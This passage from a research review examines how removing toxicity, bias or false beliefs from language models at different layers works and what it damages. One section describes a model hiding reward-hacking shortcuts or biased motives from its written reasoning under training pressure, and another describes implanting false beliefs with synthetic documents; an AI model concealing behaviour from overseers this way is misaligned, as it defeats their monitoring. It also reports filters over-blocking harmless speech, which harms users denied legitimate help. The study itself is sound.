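A removed concept can also return in a different part of the model. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models to find names in text, then deleted the half of each model's neurons that responded most to location names. In DistilBERT, which has six layers, the F1 score for finding names fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then rose to 0.92 after two passes through the training data.

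The concept shifted only modestly toward what Lo and colleagues call "earlier layers". The layer with the largest share of location neurons changed from layer 6 to layer 4 of 6 in DistilBERT, and from layer 6 to layer 5 of 6 in DistilGPT2. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the concept spread almost evenly across the layers. The concept did not become concentrated in the first third of any model.

The neurons that took over a removed concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One neuron in DistilBERT had responded to "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". This may explain why the models recovered so quickly. However, the retraining data were full of location names, so the models could also have learned the concept again from scratch.

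Developers should check every layer after any further training, because a probe on only the edited layer could miss a concept that has returned two layers below it.

All of this evidence concerns facts, secrets and names. None of these studies removed toxicity or bias at several depths and then measured how much returned, which is the comparison most needed to support early removal.

### Predicting recovery from hidden states

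Testing every edited model by attacking it is slow, so Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result of an attack from hidden states alone in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They took questions about a subject such as Harry Potter, replaced the identifying names, and subtracted the new hidden state from the original one. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

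The measure distinguished known from unknown subjects well. In all ten models tested, the differences were more scattered for invented authors than for Harry Potter. The measure predicted recovery less well. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three subjects in three models and compared the scatter with the results of four recovery tests. The best measures had rank correlations of about 0.5 with three of the tests and no reliable correlation with the fourth.

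The direction of the relationship also varied with the type of attack. More scatter was associated with less recovery when the prompt contained worked examples, but with more recovery when an attack steered the hidden states or searched for an effective string of characters. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that worked examples need one coherent direction to revive, while the other attacks work better when there are several. Until someone tests this, a developer cannot treat a high scatter score as a sign that a concept is gone.

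The prompts with examples recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so the measure was ranking very small differences. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found much stronger correlations at layers 28 and 29, with absolute values of 0.85 to 0.89. These are among the last layers, since two of the models have 32 layers and the third has 28. But the figures come from only 11 and 15 unlearned models, after a search over many layers and measures. They also concern where to look for signs of recovery, which may be far from the best place to remove a concept.

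### How firmly a model holds a new belief

Removing misinformation usually means replacing a false belief with a true one, so it matters whether the true one lasts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied the reverse by implanting false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The paper calls a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way as facts it learned normally.

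They compared three ways of implanting 24 such facts. The first was a persuasive prompt, and the second was AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents as if the false fact were true, then fine-tuned Llama on those documents and ordinary web text.

- The prompted model applied the false fact widely, even in rough calculations several steps removed from it, but often abandoned it in a debate.
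- AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests. It often implanted one consequence of the fact without the rest.
- The model trained on documents usually kept the belief, even when told that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles.

The third method failed on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

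These results are evidence against using targeted weight edits to correct misinformation, though AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage. The implanted facts came with several paragraphs of background, which Slocum and colleagues had to split into single-sentence edits. A true correction might also be more likely to persist than a false one, because it agrees with the rest of what the model has learned.

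A model can retain an old belief even after training has firmly established a new one. The document training changed only small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged, so the true baking temperature was still stored in the model. Such training may be acceptable for correcting misinformation, but it would not be enough for deleting private information.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training a model on synthetic documents to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. These beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they did not last when someone argued against them over several turns.

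### When training moves a behaviour out of sight

Penalising what a model writes could hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers penalise it during training whenever this reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. The written reasoning would look the same in both cases, so developers would have to check for shortcuts in some other way.

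This example concerns shortcuts, not toxicity. An insult has to appear in the text to offend a reader, so it cannot stay hidden the way a shortcut can. Biased decisions are a closer parallel. A model could reject a job applicant because of a stereotype but give a neutral reason. Penalizing biased explanations might then change the explanation but not the decision, though this would need its own test.

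The risk comes from training on the text. An external filter that only blocks answers does not create this risk because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. But if developers later train the model on the filter's verdicts, the model may learn to satisfy the filter without losing the behaviour.

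## What each kind of removal damages

The argument for early removal is that taking out a concept where it forms should change little else in the model. Most studies check this with perplexity or a general knowledge test, but those scores can stay steady while the model gets worse in other ways. For example, it may produce fewer stereotypes about women but more about Muslims, or lose the ability to recognise the insults it no longer writes.

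### Reducing one bias and raising another

Bias spillover is an unintended change in one kind of bias after a correction aimed at another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for it in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods to target bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and measured all four kinds of bias on StereoSet after each intervention.

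Two of the methods were projection removal at full strength. One of these acted at the second-to-last layer (31 of 32 in Mistral-7B), and the other at the last five (28 to 32 of 32). The third method was BiasEdit, applied to the second-to-last layer, and the fourth added an instruction to the prompt asking the model to avoid the bias. The main measure combines coherence with fairness:

score = m × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

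Here m is the percentage of items on which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one, and s is the percentage on which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite. A perfect model has m = 100 and s = 50, and scores 100.

Chand and colleagues found that the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for other kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5%. When they targeted race, the average score fell by 1.7 points for race itself and by 3.2 for profession.

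The 31.5% overstates how often bias spills over, because the score also falls when a model loses coherence. A model with m = 90 and s = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers m to 80 and leaves s alone, the score drops to 64, although the model is no more biased. But Chand and colleagues also plotted the preference for stereotypes separately, and many interventions that reduced it for the target did raise it elsewhere.

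Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when another category was the target. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is linked to ethnicity, gender roles and occupations in the training text. Another explanation they offer is that StereoSet has few items on religion. There were 78, compared with 976 on race, so a single item moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points.

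The methods were not very good at their main task either. Projection at one layer lowered the preference for the targeted stereotypes in 35% of runs, projection at five layers in 42.5%, and the prompt in 45%. Changing the scores at random would lower it in about half. BiasEdit did better, at 72.5%, but it was trained on StereoSet's own examples. The difference between one layer and five is three runs out of 40, and the study includes no edits in early or middle layers.

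Preference training can cause spillover too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them on all nine categories of BBQ. Overall accuracy rose in every category. But when the scene didn't give enough information to answer, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

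Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy but not BBQ's bias score, so the new errors may not follow stereotypes. The models may just have become more likely to name someone. Accuracy rose most on scenes that do give the answer, by 26.4 points on average in Mistral, and a model that names someone more often will sometimes do so when the scene doesn't give the answer. Part of Mistral's gain came from better formatting, because before training it often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed.

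### Side effects of steering

Siu and colleagues looked beyond bias. They steered three models to reduce bias or hallucination, or to increase harmful answers (a common test of steering methods), and checked for changes in seven areas using 17 datasets. They summarise the side effects in one number, called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the targeted area. Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as a loss, so entanglement measures how much performance on those datasets changed, not how much it worsened.

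Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, changed most, with losses of up to 76%. Moral judgement and political views were also unstable. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B lean further left and Llama-3.1-8B further right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average.

For each method, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target by the entanglement. The table gives these ratios for reducing bias. A negative ratio means steering made the bias scores worse.

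| Method | Where it acts | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Every layer | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| LAT | A series of layers | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| ACE | One layer | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | One layer | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | One layer | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |

DIM and ACE are the most similar pair, since both remove a direction computed from the difference between two averages. DIM, which removes it at every layer, had the better ratio of effect to side effects for bias in all three models. But neither was consistently better for hallucination, so the bias result is only weak evidence that intervening at every layer does less damage. A high ratio can also come from a small effect with tiny side effects, and no method improved bias by as much as 20%.

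Steering only when a prompt seemed to need it reduced the side effects in most cases. It worked badly for bias, probably because questions that test for bias closely resemble ordinary ones. Siu and colleagues searched for directions between about a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the layers, roughly layers 8 to 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and did not compare depths within that range.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that activation steering can also weaken a model's learned refusal of harmful requests, even when the steering is unrelated to harm.

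### What a model loses when it cannot recognise a concept

A model that can no longer tell an insult from a polite phrase becomes less useful for translation and teaching as well as moderation. A translation has to convey a slur's hostility, and a teacher may want a model to explain where the word came from. If an eraser has removed the difference between the slur and a neutral name for the same group, the model might translate a threatening message as a polite one. The same problem arises with stereotypes, since a model that no longer links "she'll probably want children soon" with discrimination can't flag it in a hiring memo.

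Removal at the output should do less harm here, though it can still interfere with an answer that has to quote the word.

There is some evidence that filtering toxic text out of training data makes models worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found this effect, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured it in a 24-layer model with 1.4 billion parameters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They kept only the least toxic 22% of the training documents, yet the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's hidden states fell only modestly, from 0.78 to 0.73. The model's error in predicting text rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic ones.

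Failing to recognize race may even increase a model's bias. Paraschou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version often failed to represent race in its early layers, which probably kept its safeguards against biased answers from activating. Deliberately erasing race from those layers could have the same effect.

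None of these experiments erased toxicity or a stereotype at a chosen layer and then tested the model on moderation or translation. Goyal and colleagues came closest when they asked a steered Gemma-2-2B about slurs. The model could still explain why slurs are harmful, so a change much weaker than erasure does not necessarily destroy a model's ability to recognize toxicity.

### Strengthening knowledge of bias

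If a model uses its knowledge of bias to avoid biased answers, erasing that knowledge would be a mistake. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite approach in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, with a method called KnowBias.

1. They ask the model simple questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, to which the expected answer is "no". About 45 questions are enough.
2. They score every MLP neuron by its contribution to the expected answer. To do this, they raise the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and add up the effect on the answer's probability.
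3. They keep the neurons that score highly on many questions, and multiply their activations by a constant above 1 whenever the model runs.

Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with seven other methods on BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and ranked all eight on each measure. The table shows the average ranks for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is best, and average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Accuracy is a range for methods that need separate versions for gender, race and religion.

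| Method | How it works | Average rank for bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 66.6% |
| KnowBias | Strengthens neurons | 2.3 | 63.7% |
| PEFT | Fine-tuning | 3.9 | 42.2–64.8% |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tuning | 3.9 | 59.0% |
| Self-Debiasing | Prompts | 4.0 | 55.0% |
| BiasEdit | Weight editing | 4.2 | 50.0–64.6% |
| CRISPR | Deletes neurons | 5.6 | 59.6–65.5% |
| LFTF | Fine-tuning of located parts | 5.8 | 66.5% |
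| FairSteer | Steering when a detector predicts bias | 6.4 | 66.9% |

The methods that did no damage, LFTF and FairSteer, also reduced bias the least. KnowBias lost about three points of accuracy but ranked much better, and it had the best average rank in all three models. Four of its twelve accuracy changes across those models were losses of between 4.8 and 5.0%, just under the 5% at which the paper marks a loss as substantial, so calling the damage "minimal" is generous.

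BiasEdit does badly in this comparison. Its gender version lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on COPA from 61% to 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the test's two options. The small losses in BiasEdit's original evaluation evidently do not hold for every model and test.

Strengthening an equal number of random neurons worked much less well than KnowBias, so the choice of neurons matters, but it is less clear that strengthening the selected ones makes the model fairer. In one StereoSet item about Eritrean men, the probability of "He was looking for a car to steal" rose from 11% to 50%, while that of a sentence about taking food to a homeless shelter fell from 84% to 50%. A person would call this a step backwards, but it improves the StereoSet score, which is best when a stereotype and its opposite are equally likely. A model with no preference between the two would also score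 well on BBQ's ambiguous scenes, where wrong answers in opposite directions cancel out.

KnowBias is suggestive evidence against erasure because it shows that neurons involved in recognising bias can help lower measured bias. A stronger test would delete those neurons and check whether biased answers increase. KnowBias searches the MLP neurons of every layer, so its results do not favour one depth.

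### Lost dialects and identities

Two studies from 2021 showed that detoxification could damage text by or about minorities. The studies used much smaller models than today's, but the cause they identified does not depend on model size.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, adjusting hidden states with PPLM, correcting next-token probabilities with GeDi, and using a filter to pick the least toxic of ten continuations. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The unaltered model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at its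 strongest setting, that ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods lowered quality more on the African-American English prompts, where the continuations also changed the subject more often.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labels on the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation, in which annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive.

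A toxicity direction computed from the same labels would partly encode the dialect whether an engineer subtracts it at layer 5 or layer 32, so removing it earlier would not correct for bad labels.

Welbl and colleagues compared filtering the training data with filtering the output. For 44% of harmless prompts, at least one of the unaltered model's 25 continuations was toxic. The strictest data filter reduced this to 17%, and an output filter that tried up to four continuations reduced it to 5%. Data filtering also raised prediction error more on text about women and ethnic minorities, and most on text about Hispanic Americans. The output filter's effect was small and similar for every group.

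That looks like a clear win for the output filter, but Welbl and colleagues warn that prediction error can hardly detect this kind of harm. If a filter lets every text through at least a fraction ε of the time, it can raise the error per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. With ε = 0.01 and n = 50, the limit is 0.09. A filter could reject 99% of texts that mention women and still look nearly harmless by this measure.

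### What current filters get wrong

Recent measurements suggest the problem with identity terms persists. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too much counter-speech (replies that argue against hate) and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so the same filter can block a group's own speech and let through attacks on that group.

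Some of the measured gaps between groups come from the test sets. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. When the researchers used the same sentences and changed only the group, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, but differences in how much real hate the classifiers missed remained.

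The clearest recent figures on dialect come from *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which tested SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier. SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% of tweets that made heavy use of African-American English. Only African-American annotators who speak the dialect labelled the second group. SpanEmo is not a safety filter, but a filter trained on similar judgements could make similar mistakes.

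Filters also react to words out of context. For example, a student's question about how not to bomb a test at school may trigger one (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with a list of sexual terms that ignores context and found agreement between 0.25 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some agreement is expected because the list does catch explicit material, but such lists are known to block sex educators and harmless writing by gay people.

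Over-blocking varies a lot between filters. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma both stopped more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3%. Both filters checked the question rather than the answer, but the comparison shows that a developer can sometimes avoid most false alarms by choosing another filter. Subtle bias is harder to filter. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests models over several turns of conversation, found biased replies among those that guard models had let through.

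A filter that chooses among finished answers is slow and takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues' version generated ten continuations for every one it delivered, and Welbl and colleagues' generated up to four. A filter that checks a single answer takes less computation, but users have to wait until it has checked the whole text or risk seeing an answer break off halfway. Probes like the one in Anthropic's two-stage system avoid much of this computation and delay. Editing the model's weights adds no delay, which is an advantage of internal removal at any layer.

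### Whether any depth does less damage

No study has yet shown that removal at one depth does less damage than removal at another for the same reduction in toxicity, bias or falsehood. The closest comparison, by Singh and colleagues in Mistral-7B, did not equalize the reduction in toxicity across depths.

No study has compared early, middle and late removal on the kinds of damage that perplexity misses. Chand and colleagues edited only the last layers and Siu and colleagues mostly the middle ones, and they used different methods and tests. A fair comparison would remove the same concept by the same amount at each depth, then check the effect on other biases, the recognition of slurs and the handling of African-American English. The claim that early removal is more precise is therefore untested on the damage that matters most. Early removal may even be less precise, because a model needs to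 recognise a concept before it can discuss it.
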